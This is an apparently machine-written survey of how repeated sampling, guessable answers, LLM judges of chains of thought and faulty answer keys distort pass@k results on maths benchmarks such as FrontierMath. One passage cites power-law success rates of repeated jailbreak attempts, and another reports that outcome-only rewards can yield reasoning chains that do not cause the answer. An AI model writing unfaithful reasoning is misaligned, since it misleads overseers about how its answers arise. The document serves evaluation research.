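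If the answers were integers from 0 to 999, random guessing would find 18% of them in 200 attempts and 98% in 4,096, so the early part of these curves is better evidence than the end. Code is harder to guess, and *LUMOS* (2026) also found that the advantage of supervised fine-tuning over RLVR grew with k on HumanEval. But it tested only up to k = 8 and compared the two kinds of training with each other, so it doesn't show whether either one falls behind the starting model.

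### Preserving and extending coverage

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, from July 2026, proposes a way to protect rare solutions. The method applies GRPO only to problems that the base model solves at least once in eight attempts. On the others, it penalizes the model being trained for drifting from the base model. On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@256 was 69.1% for the base model, 68.3% after ordinary GRPO and 73.0% after the proposed method, averaged over three training runs for each method.

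These tasks are somewhat guessable. The paper attributes most of the loss to problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of its attempts. A model choosing at random among a hundred common answers would be right 1% of the time if the correct answer was on the list, so lucky guesses would fall in the same range. The paper checks only final answers against a key, so some of the "rare correct" attempts it preserves may be guesses.

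The results also need confirmation. On both Omni-MATH and MATH-500, the paper's pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and one of its three GRPO runs match, to the decimal, those Yue and colleagues had published. A separate training run would be very unlikely to match all four GRPO scores. The paper also reports an average of 654 lost problems in that range of success rates but only 201 overall, which can't both be counts over the same set.

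Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend coverage beyond the starting model's. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then had the model imitate a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these, trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process for three rounds.

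Across five starting models, plain RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. The curriculum models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

The benchmarks were MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which all have guessable answers, and Cai and colleagues didn't check the reasoning. Some of the AIME scores are also strangely low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 16.7% and 10.0% on the two competitions before the curriculum and 20.0% and 16.7% after it, while random integers would solve about 23% of AIME problems within 256 attempts. A reasoning model that does worse than random guessing may be running out of tokens or failing to give its answer in the expected format, and some of the improvement could come from fixing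 that.

Even at face value, the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues. They had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions stays ahead of its base model at every k they tested, and the curriculum includes such solutions.

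## Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Checking for lucky answers requires reading the chains of thought. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, there were far too many to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had another language model read them.

### How CoT-Pass@K works

Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, therefore counts a correct answer only if the model acting as judge approves the reasoning. The formula is the usual estimator with one number replaced. If d of the N attempts at a problem are both correct and approved, the estimate is

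1 − C(N − d, K) / C(N, K).

When two of ten attempts are correct, pass@5 is 0.78. CoT-Pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5, if the judge approves only one of those two, and zero if it approves neither.

The judge is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It receives the problem and the solution but not the answer key. It is prompted to check the solution step by step for calculation errors, logical errors, conceptual errors and omissions, even if the final answer is right, and then to give a verdict of yes or no.

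The judge sometimes changes its verdict between runs, so Wen and colleagues judge each chain three times and combine the verdicts under three rules:

- any-correct: at least one judgment approves the chain
- majority-correct: most of the judgments approve it
- all-correct: all three approve it

If a single judgment wrongly approves a faulty chain with probability f, three independent judgments all do so with probability f³. The all-correct rule therefore guards against false approvals, and the any-correct rule guards against false rejections in the same way. But this works only if the judge's mistakes are independent. Repeating the judgment doesn't help if the judge overlooks the same flaw every time.

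### Results by benchmark

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. On pass@K, the base model caught up with or overtook the trained one as K grew, as Yue and colleagues had found for other models. The CoT-Pass@K results depended on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Largest K | Result on CoT-Pass@K | Explanation by Wen and colleagues |
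|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1,024 | Trained model leads at every K | Base model often reaches the answer by faulty reasoning |
| AIME 2025 | 1,024 | Trained model leads at every K, more clearly | Same, and the problems are newer than the base model's training data |
| AMC 2023 | 1,024 | Training has a less pronounced effect | Problems are easy for the base model, or it saw them in training |
| MATH-500 | 128 | Training has a less pronounced effect | Same as for AMC 2023 |
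| Minerva | 128 | No improvement from training | Many physics problems and free-form answers, unlike the training data |

In June 2025, Wen and colleagues concluded that pass@K is a flawed measure of reasoning because it gives credit for correct answers that "probably arise from inaccurate or incomplete chains of thought". On this view, the base model's advantage at large K comes from such answers, and training does improve reasoning.

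One example is an AIME 2024 problem about rhombuses centered at the origin, with their corners on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1. The squared length of the diagonal BD is always above 480 but can come arbitrarily close to it, and the problem asks for this bound. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would make BD² equal to 960. It then used a corner's distance from the center, half the diagonal, as each of the corner's coordinates. This second mistake halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

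In another example, about a tetrahedron, the base model used a wrong volume formula, put several lengths in the wrong places, and then gave the correct answer, 104, without finishing the calculation. The model may have remembered the answer rather than reached it by luck, because the AIME 2024 problems could have been in its training data. CoT-Pass@K is meant to exclude correct answers reached in either way.

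The evidence for the claim, though, comes from only one pair of models on two competitions with 30 problems each. On the other three benchmarks, CoT-Pass@K gives little sign that training extended what the model can solve, so it leads to much the same conclusion as pass@K. Wen and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. Further reinforcement learning on mathematics gave it no distinct advantage at large K on either AIME competition, even under CoT-Pass@K.

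### Planting errors in correct solutions

CoT-Pass@K is only as reliable as its judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges by planting errors in 720 solutions that had reached the correct answer. Two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the solutions. The problems came from AIME 2026 in English, Turkish and Portuguese, a Turkish mathematics olympiad, and Portuguese school exams.

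They made the edits with fixed rules rather than a language model, and kept each wrong number close to the original (for example, by swapping two digits). The three judges included the one Wen and colleagues had used, and all were given the original prompt, slightly extended for the Turkish and Portuguese problems. The table gives the share of solutions accepted under the majority-correct rule.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
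|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle of the chain | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the chain removed, final answer kept | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer carried through the chain | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A judge that checked every step would reject all four edited versions. These judges accepted solutions with a changed number in the middle as often as unedited ones, and removing a quarter of the chain lowered the acceptance rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 became strict only when the final answer was wrong.

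The last two rows show what else influenced the judges. Carrying the wrong answer through the chain damages more of the reasoning than changing the final answer alone, so a judge that checked the mathematics should accept it no more often. V4-Flash accepted it 7 points more often, and Qwen3.6 20 points more often. The main improvement was that the chain now agreed with the answer. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since both versions came from the same 720 solutions and the rise is statistically clear for both judges.

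Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges' verdicts depend mainly on whether the chain and answer agree. This seems too strong for V4-Flash, which still rejected three quarters of the solutions whose chain and answer agreed on the wrong value. The model may have solved the problems itself and compared answers, which would also explain why it passed faulty chains with correct answers.

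The original judge accepted the consistent version less often than the plain wrong answer, as we would expect from a judge that checks steps. But it accepted most wrong answers of both kinds. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) argue in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that checking a chain usually takes more ability than judging a final answer. If so, a judge that accepts 71% of wrong answers is a poor choice for checking chains.

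Repeating the judgments didn't help much either. V4-Flash approved chains with a changed number in about 93% of single judgments. If its mistakes were independent, it would approve only 81% of these chains all three times, but it approved 90%. With the original judge, the all-correct rule accepted 36% of the unedited solutions and 67% of the truncated ones. About one in six of this judge's runs ended without a verdict, which the rule counts as a rejection. The rule may have accepted more truncated chains simply because they were shorter, so more of their runs reached a verdict.

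Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge that the edits are artificial. They didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps. On four of the five benchmarks, the typical solution was 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, and a human grader might treat one wrong digit in a text that long as a slip. The unedited solutions may also contain errors, since the selection rules required only a correct final answer. These limitations don't explain why two judges preferred a wrong answer when it appeared throughout the reasoning.

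### A gap that shrinks in newer models

Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much the judge changes the score. With 64 attempts per problem, pass@64 minus CoT-Pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer but no chain of thought that the judge approved. They computed this difference for ten models on the three versions of AIME 2026 and the Turkish olympiad, with Qwen3.6 as the judge.

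| | Older models (Qwen2.5) | Newer models (Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at k = 1 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Gap at k = 64 | 19.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Share of correct attempts that the judge approved | 61.6% | 94.8% |

The gap shrank partly because the judge approved more of the newer models' chains. The newer models also solved most problems many times, which gave them more chances to get the one approved chain per problem that CoT-Pass@64 requires. The extra chances don't fully explain the smaller gap, because even when a model solved a problem only once or twice in 64 attempts, the judge approved 66% of the newer models' correct attempts, compared with 23% of the older models'.

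The results for the older models support Wen and colleagues more than the planted errors do. The gap grew from 2.7 to 19.7 points with repeated sampling, as it would if many of the late successes were lucky. In 116 cases, an older model solved a problem at most eight times, and in 80 of those the judge approved none of the correct attempts.

All these attempts had the right answer, so the judge's verdicts must have depended on something in the chains. The judge probably detects gross faults, such as treating a rhombus as a square, but misses a changed digit in an otherwise sound solution. Taşaltı and colleagues don't report checking the rejected chains by hand, so some may have been valid but too brief for the judge to accept. Four different judges gave nearly the same average gap for the older models (19.7 to 21.5 points), but this doesn't show that the rejections were correct, because the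 judges could share the same bias.

The base model in the comparison by Wen and colleagues was Qwen2.5-32B, one of these older models. A judge that approves too many faulty chains would raise both models' scores, and would raise the base model's score more if more of its chains are faulty, so this alone wouldn't create the trained model's lead on AIME. The lead could be an artifact if the judge rejected valid chains from the base model, or if it missed more of the trained model's errors. Wen and colleagues addressed the first possibility by reading difficult cases in which the base model had correct answers but no approved chain, and they agreed with the judge's rejections. The second possibility remains open, and the planted errors make it more plausible.

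For newer models, the token limit can affect scores far more than the judge does. On the English AIME problems, Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit for Qwen3.5 from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens per attempt, and pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. CoT-Pass@64 equaled pass@64 at both limits.

Judges can also run out of tokens before finishing a judgment. The average gap for the newer models in thinking mode (with long reasoning before the answer) was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6. Counting Gemma 4's unfinished judgments as approvals removed 93% of its gap.

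The newer models in this comparison had at most 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. The two generations also differ in many ways besides age, and the comparison can't show which difference matters. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because the gap was about as large for Qwen2.5-32B as for Qwen2.5-7B.

### How often stronger judges miss invalid reasoning

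The strongest current models might make better judges. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on solutions with valid answers but invalid reasoning. The researchers made these solutions from GSM8K, MATH and similar problems by leaving a necessary fact out of the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or substituting a circular argument. A model was counted as right if it gave such a solution less than full marks.

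The nine models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but OpenAI's o1 spotted only 25.2% of the invalid solutions, GPT-5 spotted 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best, spotted 83.4%. The models had the most trouble spotting missing steps. A group of 195 people spotted 74.5% of the invalid solutions, but they graded only GSM8K-level problems, while the models also graded harder ones. People were close to chance on missing steps, which suggests that the line between an invalid solution and a brief one isn't always clear.

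One of the examples is also debatable. In the problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution justifies its answer of 20 trucks with invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. But the solution does include the fact that 20 and its double add up to 60, which is close to a valid check.

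Sun and colleagues also tested whether the correct answer causes these mistakes. They took invalid solutions that four open models had wrongly approved and raised the final answer by one. They then copied the models' internal activations for this wrong answer into a run on the original solution. This changed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, although the written solution was the same. So the correct answer was a large part of why these models had approved the faulty reasoning.

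Smaller-scale evidence also suggests that judges are too generous about gaps in reasoning. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) found that three frontier judges gave reasoning chains high scores for completeness even when large parts were missing. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that draws a conclusion from two facts without stating the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently filling in the rule themselves.

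Judges can do better when their task is narrower. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one judge for the final answer and four others for different kinds of faulty steps. Together, the judges had an F1 score of 0.93 against human annotations (F1 falls when judges flag items they shouldn't or miss items they should flag). The result applies to inequality problems, which the judges were designed for.

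Even a good judge leaves some room for luck when K is large. Suppose an attempt reaches the right answer by luck with probability g, and the judge approves a faulty chain with probability f. A guesser's CoT-Pass@K is then

1 − (1 − g × f)^K.

With integer answers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 attempts, a random guesser has a pass@K of 64%. A judge that misses 17% of faulty chains, as Claude Fable 5 did in the test by Sun and colleagues, would reduce this to 16%. A judge with GPT-5's miss rate of 48% would reduce it to 39%, and one with the original judge's 92% miss rate for a changed number would reduce it only to 61%. These figures are only illustrations, since real guesses may be easier to spot than planted errors, but they show why an error rate that is tolerable for one attempt can matter after a thousand.

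Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that researchers using any metric of this kind publish how often the judge accepts solutions with planted errors. They also recommend reporting the judged score next to ordinary pass@k at more than one token limit, with thinking both on and off. The planted-error check took about a sixth of the judge tokens that Qwen3.6 used for the comparison of older and newer models. Judging takes a lot of compute, since Qwen3.6 wrote 0.82 tokens for every token the models had written.

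### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rewarding only correct answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the probability that a valid chain leads to the correct answer, β the same for a faulty chain, and q the share of valid chains. The average reward is qα + (1 − q)β. The expected reward for a valid chain exceeds this average by (1 − q)(α − β), and the expected reward for a faulty chain falls short of it by q(α − β). Since GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, it favors valid chains whenever α is greater than β.

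Here β is a kind of guess rate. When answers are easy to guess, β is closer to α and the push toward valid reasoning is weaker. The push also ends once every attempt in a group is correct, because GRPO then has no incorrect attempts to compare them with. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered many training problems correctly nearly every time. On a typical problem of this kind, the judge approved only about 70% of the correct attempts.

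The argument also assumes that the answer depends on the chain. If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to reason, a faulty chain is as likely as a valid one to precede a correct answer. Then α equals β, and training does not favor valid chains. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

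The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), involves cutting off the chain after each token and making the model answer at once. If p_t is the probability of the model's final answer after t tokens and p_T is the probability after the whole chain, then

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_t, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. CIR is near zero if the model was already as sure of its answer at the start as at the end. It would also be low for a chain that finds the answer in its first few lines and spends the rest checking it.

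The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), uses another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a reader. Yu and colleagues remove any statement of the answer from the chain, then ask the reader for an answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is the share of cases where the two answers match.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym. CIR fell during training on 19 tasks and SR on 17. They also trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was about 5 points less accurate on average than the direct-answer model. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. So a model can become more accurate on some tasks while writing chains that contribute nothing to its answers. An approved chain on such a task wouldn't show how the model found the answer.

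Training can correct this. On eight tasks with low scores, Yu and colleagues first had the model imitate 64 worked solutions from a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also generally improved both and left accuracy about the same.

The models were small, and many of the tasks were puzzles they could learn to solve without reasoning. Competition mathematics probably depends more on the written steps.

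Taşaltı and colleagues suggest using measures like these to settle whether RLVR extends reasoning. However, neither measure checks that the steps are valid. The rhombus solution might score well on both because its answer follows from its equation, even though the equation is wrong.

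## FrontierMath and answers too large to guess

If faulty reasoning hardly ever led to the right answer, nobody would need to judge the reasoning. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, with this in mind. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) call the problems "guessproof" in *FrontierMath*. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and reviewers check that someone who skips the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing each one.

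According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python programs before submitting a short Python function that returns the answer, often an integer or an exact symbolic expression. A script compares the result with the stored solution.

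FrontierMath answers are hard to guess, but a user can't check them without the answer key or a lot of mathematics. Agreement between several attempts is some evidence that an answer is right, because two runs are very unlikely to produce the same twelve-digit number by chance, though they may have made the same mistake.

The 1% limit is strict enough for a single attempt, but repeated sampling needs a much lower guess rate. If the guess rate were 1% on every problem, guessing alone would give a coverage of 28% after 32 attempts and 72% after 128.

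### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes an experiment from October 2025. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with ten times the usual token budget. (The plan was to use the high reasoning setting, but a bug meant that the model ran on medium.)

| Runs (N) | pass@N | Problems solved | Gain from the last doubling |
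|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 | |
| 2 | 35% | 101 | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 114 | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 123 | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 130 | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 134 | 1.5 points |

Epoch AI wanted to know whether coverage would keep growing with the logarithm of N, as some earlier results suggested. If it did, each doubling of N would add the same number of percentage points, and coverage would eventually reach 100%. If the first gain of 5.4 points had repeated with each doubling, coverage would have reached 56% at 32 runs.

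GPT-5's gains in coverage shrank by about one point with each doubling of runs. If that pattern continued, going to 64 runs would add another half a point and further doublings would add nothing, so Epoch AI estimated that coverage would level off below 50%. If the gains shrink more slowly, with each one 70% of the one before (roughly as in the last step), all further doublings together add 3.5 points, and coverage still ends just under 50%.

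As a check, Epoch AI picked ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. It solved none. This rules out a large stock of problems that GPT-5 solves about once in 50 attempts, but not ones it solves far less often. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, where the model gets each step right half the time. It would then solve the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. If all ten problems had been like this, there would have been a 38% chance of no success in the extra 1,000 attempts. The ten were also harder than GPT-5's typical failures, because Epoch AI chose them from problems that no other model had solved either.

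Epoch AI then combined these runs with 95 others from various models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Different models mostly solved the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs added only one that none of the other runs had solved. ChatGPT Agent added 14, probably because it was the only model in the collection with a web search tool.

To estimate where this total would level off, Epoch AI added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for further runs of the other models. This gave a cap of 70%, which Epoch AI presented as partly guesswork. Epoch AI also assumed that 10% of the problems contained errors, so the remaining 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

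### Why one success could count

Epoch AI treats a problem as "within reach" if any model has solved it even once, reasoning that a model that can find the right ideas once is likely to have successors that find them reliably. This argument depends on the answers being practically impossible to guess, because a lucky guess is not evidence that later models will solve the problem reliably.

The cap depends on the same premise. If every problem had even a small guess rate, coverage would keep rising toward 100%.

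Epoch AI argues that FrontierMath answers are hard to guess because they are large, and its data also support this. After 16 runs, 160 problems were still unsolved. The next 16 runs made about 2,560 attempts at these problems and solved about four more. Even if all four were lucky guesses, the average guess rate on those problems was only about 0.16%. At that rate, 32 attempts per problem would solve about 5% of the problems, so luck can explain very little of the 46% that were solved.

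The 46% is only an upper limit for a user without the answer key. Epoch AI recommends the single-run score, 29%, to anyone who wants to use a model on problems like these.

### Where the shape of a coverage curve comes from

Brown and colleagues found that many of their coverage curves roughly follow a simple formula. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write it as

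−log(coverage at k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. The right side is a power law: each doubling of k multiplies it by the same factor, 2^(−b). With a = 2 and b = 0.5, for example, coverage is 14% at k = 1, 37% at k = 4, 61% at k = 16 and 94% at k = 1,024. When coverage is high, −log(coverage) is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so the formula describes how slowly the last problems disappear.

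This is puzzling because the chance of k failures in a row on a single problem with success rate p is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential decline on individual problems, using the attempts that Brown's group had collected from Pythia models on MATH.

The power law comes from averaging over problems with very different success rates. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems whose success rate is well above 1/k, and hardly any whose rate is far below it. How fast the unsolved share falls therefore depends on how many problems have tiny success rates.

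If a benchmark's problems have success rates p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − p)^k, is 1/(k + 1). So 10% of the problems are unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. A problem with a success rate of one half has only a 0.2% chance of being unsolved after 9 attempts.

For the general case, suppose that near zero the density of success rates is C × p^(b−1), with C a constant. A smaller b means more problems close to zero. For small p, (1 − p)^k is about e^(−kp), so the unsolved share is approximately

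∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where the integral runs over p from zero upward and Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given b. This is the power law. At b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild conditions: if coverage follows the power law at large k, the success rates must have this density near zero.

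The explanation fits an exception in the data on jailbreaking, where someone tries repeatedly to make a model produce harmful output that it should refuse. For most models, the success of repeated attempts followed a power law. For Llama 3 8B, the failures disappeared faster, because every harmful prompt worked within the number of attempts allowed and no group of prompts had tiny success rates.

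The explanation applies to success rates however they arise. Rare lucky guesses, more frequent for common answers than for unusual ones, can produce the same power law found for the Pythia models on MATH, so the curve doesn't show that the models were reasoning through the harder problems. Many of these models did worse than guessing from a list of common answers.

GPT-5's curve on FrontierMath doesn't follow the power-law formula, which would multiply −log(coverage) by the same factor each time the number of runs doubles. The factor rises from 0.86 at the first doubling to 0.96 at the last. If it had stayed at 0.86, coverage after 32 runs would have been about 56% instead of 46%.

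Either many problems have success rates far below one in 32, or GPT-5 had no real chance on some of them. The 32 runs can't distinguish these cases. Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting a curve by fitting a smooth distribution to the success rates, including those too small to observe. On artificial data, this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of the usual method. But a smooth distribution doesn't allow for a share of problems with a success rate of exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% with enough attempts. The method would therefore be a poor choice for a benchmark where some problems are impossible to pass.

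### The same reasoning in three formats

The effect of the answer format on the pass@k curve is easiest to see when the model's reasoning is held fixed. Suppose a model's reasoning never succeeds on half the problems, and its success rates on the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Whenever its reasoning fails, the model picks a possible answer at random.

| Attempts | Twelve-digit integers | Integers 0 to 999 | Four options |
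|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| 10 | 45% | 46% | 97% |
| 100 | 50% | 54% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 82% | practically 100% |

With twelve-digit answers, the curve levels off at the share of problems the model can solve by reasoning, because a guess rate of about one in a trillion adds almost nothing to coverage at any practical k. With four options, correct guesses hide that limit within ten attempts. The middle column is the most misleading, because coverage seems to level off around 50% and then climbs again. Someone who saw only the results from 100 to 1,000 attempts might think the model was solving harder and harder problems.

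Real models don't always guess this evenly. OpenAI's gpt-oss never chose the right option in 80 attempts at each of 650 SuperGPQA questions, so a pass@k curve can also level off, at least for a while, in a format that is easy to guess.

### When the answer key is wrong

A problem can also be impossible to pass because its answer key is wrong. If a model finds the correct twelve-digit answer every time but the key contains a different number, the model scores zero at every k, since it could only match the key by chance. On the coverage curve, this looks the same as a problem the model can't solve.

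When answers are easy to guess, an error in the answer key lowers pass@k at small k, but the effect disappears as k grows because a model whose answers vary will eventually give the wrong letter marked as correct. Llama-3-8B did something similar on the GSM8K problem about horse races, where it sometimes produced the key's incorrect answer of $3. Errors in the key therefore affect coverage most when answers are hardest to guess.

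FrontierMath had many such errors. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that a second review of a sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark, which corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 others. These changes affected 42% of all the problems, including 128 of the 300 in Tiers 1–3.

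The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes three earlier cases, all from January 2026. On one Tier 4 problem, the grading script was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the old answers, which gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. Another Tier 4 problem had a mistake in its wording, so the models that had scored over 10% on the tier had to try the corrected version, and only two solved it.

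The third case was a public problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models gave 281,718,171,540, which is the right answer to the question as written but not to the one its author intended. They probably could not have arrived at that number without doing the mathematics.

An error in the answer key can also raise a score, if a model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. On FrontierMath, this seems to have been less common than errors that lowered scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the revised version, while their ranking stayed similar. We would expect higher scores if the old keys had mostly rejected correct answers, although removing bad problems also raises scores.

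Other benchmarks have faulty answers too. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on an analysis of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. FutureHouse, a research organization, found that about 29% of the test's biology and chemistry questions had answers that were misleading or contradicted by the published literature.

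### What became of the 70% cap

The errors undermine part of the October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI had set aside 10% of the problems for errors and concluded that another 20% were out of reach. But the revision affected 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. Together with the 70% that Epoch AI considered within reach, that is already more than 100%, so there is no longer a remainder to call too hard. (Some of the faulty problems must have been passable if the 70% was right.)

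Errors in the problems also weaken the check on ten unsolved problems. If errors were as common among these ten as in the rest of Tiers 1–3, about four would contain one, and wrong answer keys are most likely among problems that no model ever solves. A hundred more attempts at a problem with a wrong key would not measure GPT-5's ability.

The cap also applied only to the models of 2025, and newer models soon passed it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version of Tiers 1–3. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the revised version, or about 248 of the 285 private problems. All the runs up to October 2025 had together solved 165.

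Epoch AI had suggested watching whether future gains came from problems that models already solved occasionally, which would mean better reliability, or from problems that no model had solved, which would mean new abilities. At least 80 of the problems Fable 5 solved had previously counted as unsolved. GPT-5 may have solved some of these too, but been marked wrong because the answer key was wrong. Regrading GPT-5's old answers with the new keys would show how many, at least for problems whose wording didn't change.

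Progress on Tier 4 was even faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six of the 48 private problems and together solved eight, for a pass@2 of 17%. All models and runs combined had solved nine. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of its 41 private problems. OpenAI reports the best result at any reasoning setting, which is slightly more generous than choosing one setting in advance, but each problem changes the score by only 2.4 points.

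Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, bringing total coverage over all models and runs to 100%. The guessability of the answers matters a great deal when full coverage takes many runs of many models, but it matters much less here because one model gets nearly all of them right without repeated attempts. A user with a similar problem and no answer key could reasonably rely on that model's answer.

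Even when an answer is too large to guess, a model can avoid the intended mathematics by computing small cases and extrapolating from a pattern it hasn't proved. According to henry, AI had solved only three Tier 4 problems when the tier launched in July 2025, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not fully justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

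A model could also have seen the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro's results don't clearly show that this access helped. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch AI considered neither difference statistically significant.

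Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists two newer benchmarks made of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős. Their answers can't leak because nobody has found them yet.

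## Programs judged by test suites

Programs, like FrontierMath answers, are hard to guess. Confirming a FrontierMath answer takes an answer key, but anyone with a suitable set of tests can check a program by running it. The program has to pass every test to count as correct.

### Why luck rarely produces a working program

If every test expects "yes" or "no", a program that answers at random passes one test half the time, but it passes all 20 tests in a suite only about once in a million attempts. Most tests expect a number, a list or a longer text, which is much harder to guess.

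Most wrong programs that pass a test suite are nearly correct. A typical one handles ordinary inputs correctly but fails on an edge case such as an empty list. If it passes ten ordinary tests, it will probably pass a hundred more, so extra tests help only if they include a case it gets wrong.

### Ten thousand attempts at contest problems

CodeContests is a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. In 2024, Brown and colleagues asked for Python solutions to 140 of them. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had a pass@1 of 0.02%, and its coverage after 10,000 attempts was 7.1%, or about ten problems.

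Gemma-2B's successes were concentrated on about ten problems, where it passed roughly 0.3% of the time. A guesser with a small chance on every problem would not produce this pattern. If Gemma-2B had had the same 0.02% chance on every problem, its coverage would have been about 86%.

Every Pythia model scored zero on these problems, although Pythia models did solve problems in MATH. This is only weak evidence that programs are hard to guess, because the models may have been trained on too little code to write valid Python.

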